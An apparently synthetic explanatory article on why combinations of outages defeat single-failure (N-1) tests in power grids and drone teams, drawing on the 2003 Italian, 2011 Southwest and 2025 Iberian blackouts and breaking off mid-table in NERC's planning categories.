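# Finding combinations of failures that single-failure tests miss in power grids and multi-agent control

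## Outages, cascades and the number of possible combinations

A power grid can lose one transmission line with no effect on its customers and then black out when a second line fails. For example, a town might draw 180 megawatts (MW) through three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Normally each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits. If a second fails, the last line has to carry the full 180 MW, its protection switches it off within seconds, and the town loses power. An engineer who tests the lines one at a time will find three harmless failures and miss the blackout that follows from losing any two. A national grid has millions of pairs of lines, nearly all of them harmless to lose, and the problem is to find the few that are dangerous.

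### The parts of a grid

Power enters a grid at generators and leaves it at loads, meaning anything that draws power, from a house to a steelworks. Both connect to the grid at buses, the junctions where lines meet. A branch is a line or transformer that connects two buses; transformers also change the voltage. Each branch has a flow limit, usually because too much current heats a line, making it stretch and sag toward trees.

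A protective relay measures the current or voltage at a component and opens a circuit breaker when the reading stays out of bounds for too long. This protects the equipment but disconnects a line from the grid. In *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) gave every branch in their simulated grid a relay that trips it after five seconds at 50% above its limit, and sooner if the overload is larger. Under that rule, the town's last line, at 80% above its limit, would trip after about three seconds. Eppstein and Hines acknowledge that relays of this kind are becoming less common on high-voltage grids, but they use the rule as a stand-in for several ways a line can drop out, including sagging into vegetation and being disconnected by an operator who will not tolerate the overload.

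### Terms for failures

A component is any part that can fail separately, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. An outage is the loss of a component from service for any reason, such as a lightning strike or a mistaken switching order. A contingency is a set of one or more outages, such as the loss of lines 1 and 2, that somebody tests against the system, usually in a simulator.

A system is N-1 secure if it can lose any one of its N components without breaking an operating limit. The town's supply meets this standard, with 10 MW to spare on each surviving line. On a full-sized grid, the limits cover voltage and stability as well as flow. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more loosely, for a grid in which no single outage causes a cascade. A grid can meet this looser standard and still fail the stricter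 one. For example, an outage might overload a neighbouring line, which then trips without causing further outages. Eppstein and Hines prepared their test grid by raising 12 flow limits until no single branch outage could set off a system-wide failure.

The European Union's regulation on operating transmission systems applies the criterion to a list of contingencies. Operators simulate each contingency on the list, and the components still in service must cope with it while staying within the limits. The regulation calls simultaneous failures "exceptional" if they share a cause and "out-of-range" if they do not. "Out-of-range" also covers very large losses of generation.

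An N-k contingency is the loss of k components at once or close together, where k is at least two. For example, two lines that fail within a few seconds of each other in the same storm make an N-2 contingency. If the failures are half an hour apart, operators can change the dispatch, which is the chosen output and voltage settings of the generators, to reduce the load on the weak spot before the second failure. Planners call this less severe case N-1-1.

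A cascade is a chain in which the first outages overload or disconnect further components. The failure of the town's third line is a cascade of one step. On a larger grid, its 180 MW would shift to lines further out, and some of those would overload and trip, until no remaining component was over its limit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, defines cascading as the "uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements triggered by an incident at any location", as quoted in ps-wiki's *Cascading*. Under NERC's definition, the interruption is also widespread and cannot be contained within an area that studies determined in advance. Researchers also use the word for chains that stop early, and Clarfeld and colleagues note that most cascades do not get far.

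Cascades that spread far often cause islanding, the splitting of a network into electrically separate parts. Each part must then balance its own generation and demand. Where generation falls short, operators or automatic equipment disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding.

A minimal failing set is a set of outages that causes system failure although no smaller part of it does. Eppstein and Hines call these sets "malignancies". The town's lines 1 and 2 form such a set. Losing all three lines also blacks out the town, but that set is not minimal because losing lines 1 and 2 is enough. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, claim that most, but not all, larger sets containing a minimal failing set also fail. An extra outage can occasionally help. Clarfeld and colleagues cite work on a simple model of communication networks which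 suggests that deliberately removing key components directly after the first failures can shrink the cascade.

All of this depends on what counts as system failure, which has no agreed definition. Simulators give each outcome a severity score, such as the megawatts of load lost, and the researcher picks a threshold for failure. Eppstein and Hines count a failure when at least 10% of the buses have lost their connection to the largest island. Clarfeld and colleagues count one when the grid has shed at least 5% of its load, so a pair of outages that sheds 4% is not a failure under their definition.

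### Working out where the power goes

To test a contingency, a simulator has to calculate the voltages and line flows in the remaining network from its generation and demand. This calculation is called the power flow. Power divides over all the available paths according to the laws of electric circuits, so operators cannot choose which line it takes, and an outage in one place changes the flows in many others. The line outage distribution factor is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another given line. When the town loses its first line, that share is one half for each of the other two.

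The AC power flow equations are the full nonlinear version. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each bus rises and falls in a wave, so it has both an amplitude (the height of the wave) and a phase angle (its timing relative to the other buses). There are also two kinds of power. Real power does the work that customers pay for, while reactive power swings back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. Keeping the voltage from dropping too far depends largely on the local supply of reactive power. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, first solve the AC equations for the unknown amplitudes and angles, then compute the reactive power each generator must supply and the power a balancing bus must provide.

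The DC version is a linear approximation. Its name is misleading, since the grid it describes still runs on alternating current; only the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. It takes every voltage amplitude to be normal, ignores reactive power and losses, and treats the differences in phase angle as small. The flow on a line is then proportional to the angle difference between its two ends:

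flow from bus i to bus j = (angle at i − angle at j) ÷ reactance of the line

Reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current, so a line with half the reactance carries twice the flow for the same angle difference. A computer solves such equations quickly and reliably, which matters when there are millions of cases to run. However, a DC model cannot show a voltage collapse, in which the voltage sinks even though the lines may be within their flow limits. An AC model can, but it takes more computing, and sometimes the solver finds no solution. Eppstein and Hines defend their choice of a DC model by pointing out that the modeller must then decide whether this means a blackout or a numerical problem.

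### Teams of automated controllers

The same problem occurs wherever several parts back each other up, including in teams of automated controllers. An agent is one automated decision-maker in a system of several, such as a drone or a substation controller. Multi-agent control means choosing the agents' actions so that the whole team does its job, even though each agent may have only part of the information.

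*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) includes a team of drones that must fly to a goal while every drone stays in contact with the rest, directly or through others. Their radios have a limited range, and an uncertain wind pushes them around. Suppose that five drones form a ring, each in contact with its two neighbours. Messages can go round the other way if one radio link fails, but the failure of any two links splits the team into two groups that can't communicate, which no test of a single link will reveal.

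Dawson and Fan use the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian to measure how close the team is to splitting. The Laplacian is a table of numbers built from which team members can reach each other, and this eigenvalue is zero exactly when the network has split into disconnected parts. For the five-drone ring with all links at full strength, it is 1.38. It falls to 0.38 when one link fails and to zero when a second fails. Their cost function adds 0.01 to the eigenvalue and takes the reciprocal, so the connectivity part of the cost would rise from about 0.7 to 2.6 after the first failure and to 100 after the second. The first failure uses up most of the safety margin but raises the cost only slightly, much as the town's first lost line brought the others to 90% of their limit without affecting anyone.

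### How many combinations there are

The obvious remedy is to test every combination. If the order of the outages does not matter, the number of ways to choose k of N components is N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!), where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Eppstein and Hines used a model of the Polish grid at its 2004 winter peak, a medium-sized network by international standards, with 2,383 buses and 2,896 branches. It has 2,896 × 2,895 ÷ 2, or 4,191,960, possible pairs of branches. The times below assume, for illustration, that each simulation takes one second and that they run one after another.

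| Branches lost together | Combinations | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,896 | 48 minutes |
| 2 | 4,191,960 | about 49 days |
| 3 | about 4.04 billion | about 128 years |
| 4 | about 2.92 trillion | about 93,000 years |

A thousand processors could test all the pairs in just over an hour and the triples in about 47 days, but the sets of four would still take about 93 years. Clarfeld and colleagues therefore judge exhaustive search slow but feasible for pairs, and infeasible for anything larger on a big grid. Their other test case, a synthetic network covering the western United States, has 12,706 branches, a little over four times as many as the Polish model. The larger network has about 81 million pairs and 342 billion triples.

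The real count is larger because the answers hold for only one level of demand and one dispatch, and both change through the day. Checking every pair for each of 24 hourly dispatches would take more than three years of computing at the same speed. The order of outages can also matter, and simulating every order doubles the number of runs for pairs and multiplies the number for triples by six. If k is not fixed in advance, the candidates are all subsets of the network's lines, so a small test grid with 20 lines has 1,048,576 and one with 80 has about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

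In some systems the conditions vary continuously, so no list of combinations could be complete. In the grid studies of Dawson and Fan, a line can be partly impaired, with a strength anywhere on a continuous scale, and the wind acting on the drones is a continuous field that takes more than a thousand numbers to describe. Each combination is a point in a space with many dimensions.

### Two aims of a search

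Nobody can test every combination, so a search has to be selective, and what it should select depends on how the result will be used. One aim is to find the set of outages with the highest severity. An operator wants this to check that a dispatch will hold, or to see what a well-informed attacker could do.

"Worst" needs a restriction, because the most severe contingency on any grid is the loss of everything, which is useless to know. The usual restriction is to fix k and search for the worst pair or triple. Dawson and Fan prefer to weigh severity against prior probability, the assumed chance of a failure before considering its consequences. Their grid tests assume that each line fails independently with a probability of 5%, so a set of six outages has to be far more damaging than a pair to rank as high.

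The other aim is to find a large, representative sample of the dangerous combinations, which is needed to estimate risk. Clarfeld and colleagues define the risk from one set of outages as its probability times the size of the blackout, and the risk to the grid as the sum of these risks over all the minimal failing sets. Suppose the worst pair on some grid would cut off 5,000 MW once in 10,000 years, while a hundred lesser pairs would each cut off 500 MW once in 1,000 years. The worst pair adds 0.5 MW a year to the sum and the lesser pairs together add 50 MW a year, so a search that returned only the worst pair would find about 1% of the risk.

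A collection also shows which components recur, which helps a planner who can afford only a few upgrades. For this purpose the sample has to be unbiased, meaning that the method does not favour some failing sets of a given size over others. Eppstein and Hines observe that optimisation methods can find a few of the most damaging contingencies but are not designed to produce large unbiased collections. Dawson and Fan make a similar criticism of optimisation in robotics, where a search typically ends with a single counterexample. However, an unbiased sample of a thousand dangerous pairs can easily miss the worst one, so it is of little use to an operator who needs a guarantee against the worst case.

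## Why two outages can do more than the sum of each

When a line fails, its flow moves to other lines. If two lines fail together, the flow added to a third line can be several times the sum of what each failure would add alone. This is because part of the first line's flow would have moved to the second line, and if the second line is out too, that part has to go somewhere else.

### The double-outage formula

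Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, write the line outage distribution factor from a lost line x to another line y as

L(y,x) = (flow on y after − flow on y before) ÷ flow on x before

If x carried 80 MW and its loss raises the flow on y from 50 to 70 MW, the factor is 0.25. The factor is negative if the change is opposite to the direction chosen as positive for y. In the DC model, the factors depend on the network and not on demand or dispatch, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every hour of the day.

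For the loss of x and y together, Turitsyn and Kaplunovich give the change in flow on a third line z, where f(x) and f(y) are the flows on the two lines before they failed:

change on z = [L(z,x) × (f(x) + L(x,y) × f(y)) + L(z,y) × (f(y) + L(y,x) × f(x))] ÷ [1 − L(x,y) × L(y,x)]

Every quantity on the right side of the formula comes from the normal state or from single outages. An N-1 study therefore produces the numbers needed to calculate the effect of a pair, but a list of which single outages passed or failed omits them. The formula also takes so little computation that programs can use it to rule out most pairs without simulating them.

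Suppose the town from the earlier example now draws 300 MW through three identical lines, each with a limit of 220 MW. Each line carries 100 MW. Every factor is still 0.5, so one failure leaves 150 MW on each of the other two. Adding two single-outage effects of 50 MW to the last line's 100 MW predicts 200 MW, which looks safe. The formula gives

change on the last line = [0.5 × (100 + 0.5 × 100) + 0.5 × (100 + 0.5 × 100)] ÷ [1 − 0.5 × 0.5] = 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200 MW

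so the last line has to carry 300 MW, as it must if the town is to keep its supply. That is 36% over the limit. Under the relay rule of Eppstein and Hines the line trips after about seven seconds, and the town loses power.

The simple sum misses 100 MW because it assigns that flow to lines that are out. When the first line fails, its 100 MW splits into 50 MW for the last line and 50 MW for the second line. The second line is also out, so its 50 MW splits again, with 25 MW going to the last line and 25 MW back to the first, and so on. The last line therefore receives 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 MW from each lost line, as much as it would receive if a line carrying 200 MW failed alone.

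The denominator accounts for this back-and-forth. It is close to one when the two lost lines hardly affect each other, and it shrinks when each is the other's main alternative path. For example, suppose a town draws 190 MW through two strong lines carrying 90 MW each and a weak one carrying 10 MW. If one strong line fails, 90% of its flow moves to the other strong line and only 9 MW to the weak one. Adding 9 MW for each lost strong line to the weak line's original 10 MW gives 28 MW, but with both strong lines out, the weak line would have to carry all 190 MW. The denominator in this case is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19.

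The formula's denominator reaches zero when the pair splits the grid. If the town had only the two strong lines, each would take over all of the other's flow, so both factors would be one, and losing both lines would leave no path for the power. The formula then gives no answer, because the result depends on how each island balances its generation and demand. Soltan and Zussman's *Quantifying the Effect of k-line Failures in Power Grids* derives a version for k lines and proves that it works only if the remaining grid stays connected. Eppstein and Hines found 336 pairs of branches that caused system failure in their Polish model, and the formula missed 116 of them because they separated part of the network.

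### Shared backup paths

The three lines into the town obviously back each other up, but this kind of dependence is harder to spot on a meshed grid. Kaiser, Strake and Witthaut (2019), in *Collective effects of link failures in linear flow networks*, sent one unit of power across a small square grid with 12 links. The busiest link carried 0.5 units. One outage alone raised this to 0.57, and another alone raised it to 0.625. Adding both increases to the original 0.5 gives about 0.7, but the correct flow with both outages is 1.0. If the link's limit were 0.9, a check based on the sum would miss the overload.

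*Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (Thacker, 2026) gives a four-bus example in which losing either of two lines alone doesn't change the flow on a third line, but losing both raises it from 1.7 to 30 MW. The first line normally carries no power, so losing it alone has no effect, but it takes over the second line's flow when the second fails. A planner who paired the outages with the largest individual effects would put this pair last. Similarly, on a 1,354-bus test system, the worst pair for one line included an outage that ranked 1,428th out of 1,429 by its effect on that line alone.

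Eppstein and Hines compared their 336 failing pairs of branches with 336 harmless pairs that had carried similar flows before the outages, and found no significant difference in the properties of the individual branches. The branches in the failing pairs did tend to be closer together, both electrically and in the number of steps between them, although the two groups overlapped considerably. This suggests that the danger depends mostly on how the two branches relate to each other, which can't be measured by testing each branch alone.

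The interaction between two outages can also reduce the load on a link, so adding their separate effects does not give a reliable lower estimate of their combined effect. In another of Kaiser and colleagues' examples, the busiest link carried 0.6 units after one outage and 0.52 after the other, but 0.5 after both. In a third example, each outage alone increased the flow on a link, but the two together reversed its direction.

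All these figures come from the DC model. Thacker compared linear and AC results on a 118-bus system and found that line flows differed little for most pairs. A linear model most understates the effects of pairs that push the grid far from its normal state, including those for which the AC equations have no solution.

### Thresholds

Two outages can also be dangerous when their effects simply add up. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 60 MW, and two distant outages each add 25 MW to it. With either outage alone, the line carries 85 MW and passes the test. Neither outage affects the other, so with both the line carries 110 MW. Under the relay rule of Eppstein and Hines, this overload trips the line after 25 seconds, and the 110 MW shifts to other lines.

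Two outages can do more than the sum of each because power flow changes smoothly, while protection either leaves a component in service or disconnects it. Different components also respond to different quantities. *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) models lines that trip on too much current and generating units that trip when the frequency strays too far, so a failure of one kind can set off the other. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) applies a similar rule to voltage. Each unit has some margin before it trips, and each trip may use up the margin of other units.

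Because of thresholds, the severity of single outages can be a poor guide to the severity of combined outages. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) splits the severity of a contingency into the effects of single outages and the interactions between them. In the three-line town, losing any one line cuts off no load, but losing any two cuts off 300 MW, so the severity of a double outage comes entirely from the interaction.

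### Hidden failures in protection

A hidden failure is a defect in a relay or its associated equipment that has no effect until another event exposes it. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, the report that set out the concept, lists failed parts, wrong settings and wrong connections as examples. It uses the term "region of vulnerability" for the area in which a disturbance would activate the defect.

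Suppose somebody has set the relay on the town's second line to trip at 140 MW instead of 220 MW. Nobody notices the error at the usual 100 MW. When the first line fails, the second carries 150 MW and its relay disconnects it, turning one fault into a double outage and leaving 300 MW for the last line. The grid would still pass a simulated N-1 test, because the simulator assumes that every relay has its intended setting.

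*Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) models how one line outage can lead to others. When a line trips, every line that shares a bus with it is exposed to a wrong trip by its relay. The probability of a wrong trip is 1% in the base case while the exposed line is within its limit, and it rises to 100% at 1.4 times the limit. The first outage therefore exposes neighbouring lines to wrong trips and may also load them more heavily, which makes a wrong trip more likely.

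A relay can fail by not tripping when it should or by tripping when it should not, and engineers have generally chosen to work harder to prevent the first. PSERC (2002), a university research centre for power systems, describes hidden failures as a natural result of this choice. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported protection errors. Protection errors are not especially rare. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western North American grid, reported that 4.3% of protection operations in the last quarter of 2025 were incorrect in one of these two ways, and rated that figure as favourable.

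### Control actions after the first outage

A controller can respond correctly to the first failure and make the second one worse. Suppose an outage pushes line A to 105 MW, above its limit of 100 MW. The controller changes the dispatch to move 30 MW from line A to line B, which raises line B from 50 to 80 MW. Both lines are now within their limits. But if line B fails, 40% of its flow moves to line C, which carries 60 MW and has a limit of 90 MW. Before the controller acted, losing line B would have brought line C to 80 MW. Now it would bring line C to 92 MW, which is over the limit. A single-failure test that starts from the normal dispatch misses this overload because the controller has not yet moved any power to line B.

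Some automatic schemes disconnect equipment to protect the rest of the grid. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) uses 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in Washington and Oregon. In groups of three or more connected lines that went out within the same minute, dispatchers attributed 12% of the outages to such schemes.

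Preparing for the second outage is also harder than preparing for the first, because the operator does not know which one will come, and different second outages may require opposite changes to the same generator's output. Thacker tested 177 first outages on the 118-bus system at its highest loading, with each generator able to change its output by 10% of its capacity. For 68 of them, no redispatch protected the grid against every second outage. In five of these cases, the operator could have prepared for each critical second outage separately, but not for all of them with the same dispatch.

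### When single-outage tests are enough

Testing one failure at a time is adequate if pairs of failures are harmless or almost never happen. For pairs to be harmless, the components must be weakly coupled, and the margins must be large enough to absorb the sum of the two separate effects plus the error in that sum. Weak coupling keeps the error small. For example, suppose two lines carry 100 MW each, and each would pick up 10% of the other's flow if the other failed alone. When both fail, each acts as if it had carried 111 MW, so the sum is only about 10% too low.

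Most pairs on a large grid are weakly coupled. Kaiser and colleagues measure coupling by the square root of L(x,y) × L(y,x), which had a correlation above 0.9 with the overall strength of the interaction on six test networks. On Thacker's 1,354-bus system, it exceeded 0.1 for only 6,904 of about a million pairs. Margins vary more, because they shrink as demand rises. Chen and colleagues argue that outages occur almost independently at very low loading, because they have so little effect on other components, but that any outage would start a cascade if every component were near its limit.

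Double outages are much more common than chance would produce. In the Bonneville grid records that Dobson and colleagues analysed, 11,836 groups of connected lines went out within the same minute. Of these groups, 93% contained a single line, 5% contained two and 2% contained three or more. If outages struck independently and evenly through the year, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain a second line. Protection and shared causes such as lightning evidently account for the difference. Eppstein and Hines write that the N-1 criterion works well when multiple failures are too rare to matter, but these records do not support that condition.

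### Two relay drones

The same reasoning applies to a team of drones. Suppose two groups of drones are too far apart to communicate directly, and two relay drones between them each pass on half of the messages. If either relay fails, the other takes over all its traffic and the team stays connected. If both fail, the team splits, just as the ring of five drones split when it lost two links. Each relay takes on 100% of the other's load, so both factors in the formula are one and the denominator is zero.

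The other mechanisms have counterparts too. The surviving relay may be unable to handle twice the traffic, so messages arrive too late to prevent a collision. One relay may have a wrong radio setting that nobody notices while the other still works. Or the controller may respond to the first loss by moving the surviving relay midway between the groups, at the edge of its range to both, where a gust that would have been harmless before breaks the connection.

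A third relay with enough capacity would make the loss of any two harmless. Without one, testing the relays separately is enough only if both are unlikely to fail on the same flight. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing during a flight, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, which may be acceptable. But if one jammer disables both at once, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of meeting the jammer.

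## What real blackouts and grid rules show about multiple failures

Italy lost its power supply on 28 September 2003 after two lines in Switzerland failed 24 minutes apart. Operators could have prevented the second failure, so the blackout was partly due to not readjusting the grid after the first. In the US Southwest in 2011, a single outage started a cascade. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the cascade spread through generators rather than overloaded lines.

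### Italy, 28 September 2003

At 3 a.m. Italy was importing 6,951 MW, about a quarter of its load. Consumption was close to its weekly minimum, but the lines from the north were heavily loaded because buyers imported as much cheap power as the grid allowed at all hours. Pumps refilling hydroelectric reservoirs were using about 3,500 MW. A planner who tested only the hours of peak demand would have missed this situation.

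The main account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. At 03:01:42 the Mettlen–Lavorgo line, carrying 86% of its maximum, sagged toward a tree, current jumped across, and the line tripped. The load on the neighbouring Sils–Soazza line rose to about 110% of its capacity. UCTE calculated that Sils–Soazza could carry this for about 15 minutes before its conductors passed 80°C and hung too low.

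ETRANS, the Swiss grid coordinator, first tried, with the line's owner, to put Mettlen–Lavorgo back into service. An automatic device blocked the attempt because the phase angles at the line's two ends differed by 42 degrees, and the device allowed only 30. At 03:11 ETRANS phoned the Italian operator, GRTN, and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. The cut took effect at 03:21, but it was too small and came too late. At 03:25:21 Sils–Soazza tripped after contact with a tree. Within about 12 seconds Italy had lost its remaining connections to the European grid, and two and a half minutes later the Italian grid collapsed. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for their power to return.

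ETRANS's N-1 test had correctly predicted the overload on Sils–Soazza. The remedy on its checklist was to ask Italy to stop its pumps, which GRTN could do in about five minutes. UCTE concluded that the grid was N-1 secure before the first failure, because this remedy existed and would have been sufficient.

The Italian and French energy regulators rejected that conclusion. AEEG and CRE's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) points out that UCTE's own rules allowed an operator to count on a neighbour's help only if the neighbour had agreed in advance. GRTN denied that it had agreed to keep pumps available for this purpose, and the Swiss companies produced no evidence that it had. Neither investigation was entirely neutral. Representatives of the grid operators involved sat on UCTE's committee, while AEEG and CRE had to judge the Swiss companies without data that the companies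 refused to supply. But the regulators have the better argument on whether the grid was secure, because a remedy that nobody has arranged in advance may not be available when the line fails.

This dispute affects how a search should treat the event. In a simulator where the remedy always works, losing the Mettlen–Lavorgo line is harmless. The search can find the dangerous combination, loss of the line and failure of the remedy, only if the simulator also allows the remedy to fail.

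Even a simple search over pairs of lines would have included the two Swiss lines. The N-1 test already showed that losing one overloaded the other, and both had failed together in September 2000. Judging how severe the loss of both lines would be is harder. In May 1993 a cascade of line trips had also cut most of Italy off from the European grid, leaving it 4,100 MW short. Automatic disconnection of pumps and customers stabilised the frequency at about 48.8 Hz (normally 50 Hz), and the isolated grid survived.

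In 2003 the Italian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe before Italy separated from the European grid, and the voltage in northern Italy collapsed. As a result, 21 of the 50 large thermal units tripped before the frequency reached 47.5 Hz, the level at which the system failed. A DC power flow would have shown the overloaded lines but could not have distinguished the 2003 outcome from the 1993 one. UCTE later recommended that operators analyse stability "even in the case of N-2 contingencies".

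### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

The Southwest blackout began with the loss of one 500-kilovolt (kV) line, Hassayampa–North Gila in Arizona. According to Mirheydar's *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (2012), the line tripped during maintenance work and its power moved to the lower-voltage networks beneath it. Voltages dropped, equipment overloaded, and lines and generators tripped. Two automatic schemes also operated, one of which separated the region from a neighbouring part of the grid. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and cut power to about 2.7 million customers, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that the entire San Diego area lost power, some of it for up to 12 hours.

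The grid was therefore not N-1 secure, and an accurate test would have shown this. Troutman Energy Report (2012), a law firm's summary of the official findings, lists why operators did not know. Their next-day operating models contained outdated information about neighbouring networks, and they could not see enough of those networks in real time. They did not consistently recognise how much equipment below 100 kV could affect the main grid, or set valid operating limits. They also had not properly studied and coordinated their automatic protection schemes.

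A test can miss an overload if its model oversimplifies the lower-voltage network. Suppose a 500 kV line carries 1,000 MW, and 8% of that would shift to a lower-voltage transformer if the line failed. The transformer has only 60 MW of spare capacity, so the extra 80 MW would overload it. If the model represents the lower-voltage network as a fixed load, the 80 MW has no path through it, and the test shows no overload.

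The components that mattered in the 2011 blackout were the first line to fail, the lower-voltage equipment that took over its flow, and the automatic schemes. Only the line had to fail independently. An accurate model would have made it unnecessary to search pairs of failures, but even a search over triples would have missed the lower-voltage paths if the model left them out.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

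The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. A panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final official findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, fast reductions in generation and generator disconnections.

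Grids have voltage problems when they carry too little power as well as too much. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power trips, the voltage rises, and the next generator may trip to prevent damage.

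The problems on 28 April began with the opposite condition, low voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, describes an oscillation at 12:03 that lasted almost five minutes and pulled voltages down. A second followed at 12:19. Operators connected additional lines and cut exports to France and Portugal to calm the oscillations, and they disconnected shunt reactors to bring the voltage back up. These measures worked but left the grid more lightly loaded and pushed the voltage higher. As in the redispatch example in the previous section, a correct response to one problem reduced the margin for the next.

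At 12:30 the voltage was still within Spain's limits, but the upper limit on the 400 kV network was 435 kV, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the sequence of events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
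| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Automatic load shedding then raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines. By 12:33:24 the Spanish grid had collapsed. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all of the load in both countries.

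Red Eléctrica argues that the causes went beyond the N-1 criterion, and it has an interest in this conclusion because it was responsible for operating the grid. The 355 MW in Granada was lost when a single transformer tripped, and an N-1 test should cover the loss of one transformer. But the grid was already unsteady by then. Smaller generators had dropped out during the previous minute, and other plants were absorbing less reactive power as they reduced their output.

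Whether a test would have passed at 12:32 depends on what the simulator did after the first trip. Suppose the voltage is 434 kV, and losing any one of three plants raises it by 5 kV. The second plant disconnects at 438 kV and the third at 442 kV. If the first plant fails, the voltage rises to 439 kV and the second plant trips. That raises the voltage to 444 kV, so the third trips too. If the voltage had started at 430 kV, the same failure would have raised it only to 435 kV, and the other two plants would have stayed connected. A simulator that keeps the other plants running at any voltage would show 439 kV in the first case, which breaches the limit but is not a blackout.

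The important combination was high voltage, little capacity to lower it, and the loss of a plant that was absorbing reactive power. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed ratio of real to reactive power and did not respond to voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators connected shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. EPRI, in an analysis sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, found that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. One such plant had dropped out the night before and was not replaced.

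A search over line outages would have missed this, because the lines to France and Morocco disconnected only after the generators had. A DC model would also have missed it, because it assumes every voltage is normal. A search could have included the event if it had varied the starting voltage, the plants available to control it and the settings at which generators disconnect, and used an AC model that followed the voltage second by second. But some of the data for such a search did not exist. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings departed from the requirements, which is a form of hidden failure. Red Eléctrica estimates that small installations it could not observe, such as rooftop solar panels, had reduced their output by nearly 700 MW at about 12:22.

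The warning thresholds were not designed for such a fast event. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a reposted section of the panel's report, notes that the Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count the overvoltage that brought down the grid.

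### Becoming N-1 secure again

After any outage, the grid may no longer survive the loss of another component. Operators first bring flows and voltages back within their limits. Then they test the loss of each remaining component from the grid's new state, and change the dispatch, switch lines or disconnect load until no single further outage would break a limit.

In the town with three 100 MW lines, one failure leaves the other two carrying 90 MW each, and losing either would cause a blackout. An operator can make the supply N-1 secure again by starting an 80 MW generator in the town. The lines then carry 50 MW each, and if one fails the other carries 100 MW. If the generator fails instead, the lines return to 90 MW each.

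AEEG and CRE distinguish two ways of applying the N-1 rule. Under the preventive version, the grid stays within its limits after an outage without anyone acting. Under the corrective version, a line may exceed its limit for a set time if the operator has prepared a way to relieve it. The corrective version lets a grid carry more power in normal conditions but makes its safety depend on the operator's speed. In 2004 NERC allowed at most 30 minutes to return within limits, and Nordel, the association of Nordic operators, allowed 15. UCTE's rules only required operators to restore N-1 security as soon as possible.

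The longer this interval lasts, the more likely a second failure becomes. A line that fails once a year on average has a chance of about one in 35,000 of failing in any given quarter of an hour, and twice that in half an hour. This assumes that the first outage does not affect the second line, but in 2003 the first outage caused Sils–Soazza to heat up throughout the interval, so a second failure became more likely with every minute of delay.

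Some remedies are also too slow to prevent a blackout. Shortly after the second Iberian oscillation, Red Eléctrica chose a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00, almost 90 minutes after the blackout.

### The North American planning standard

NERC's planning standard TPL-001 specifies which failures a planner must study years in advance. Version TPL-001-5.1 took effect in the United States in July 2023. It sorts events into categories P0 to P7, for which the grid must meet set requirements, and a separate group of extreme events. The table gives a simplified version of the categories. Its last column shows whether the planner may rely on cutting off customers beyond those the outage itself disconnects.

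| Category | What the planner simulates | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | No outage | No |
| P1 | Loss of one component, such as a generator, line or transformer | No, with small exceptions |
| P2 | One event at a line section, busbar or circuit breaker, which may disconnect several components | Depends on the event and voltage |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, readjustment, then loss of another component | No, with small exceptions |
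| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that fails to open | Mostly only at 300 kV or below |
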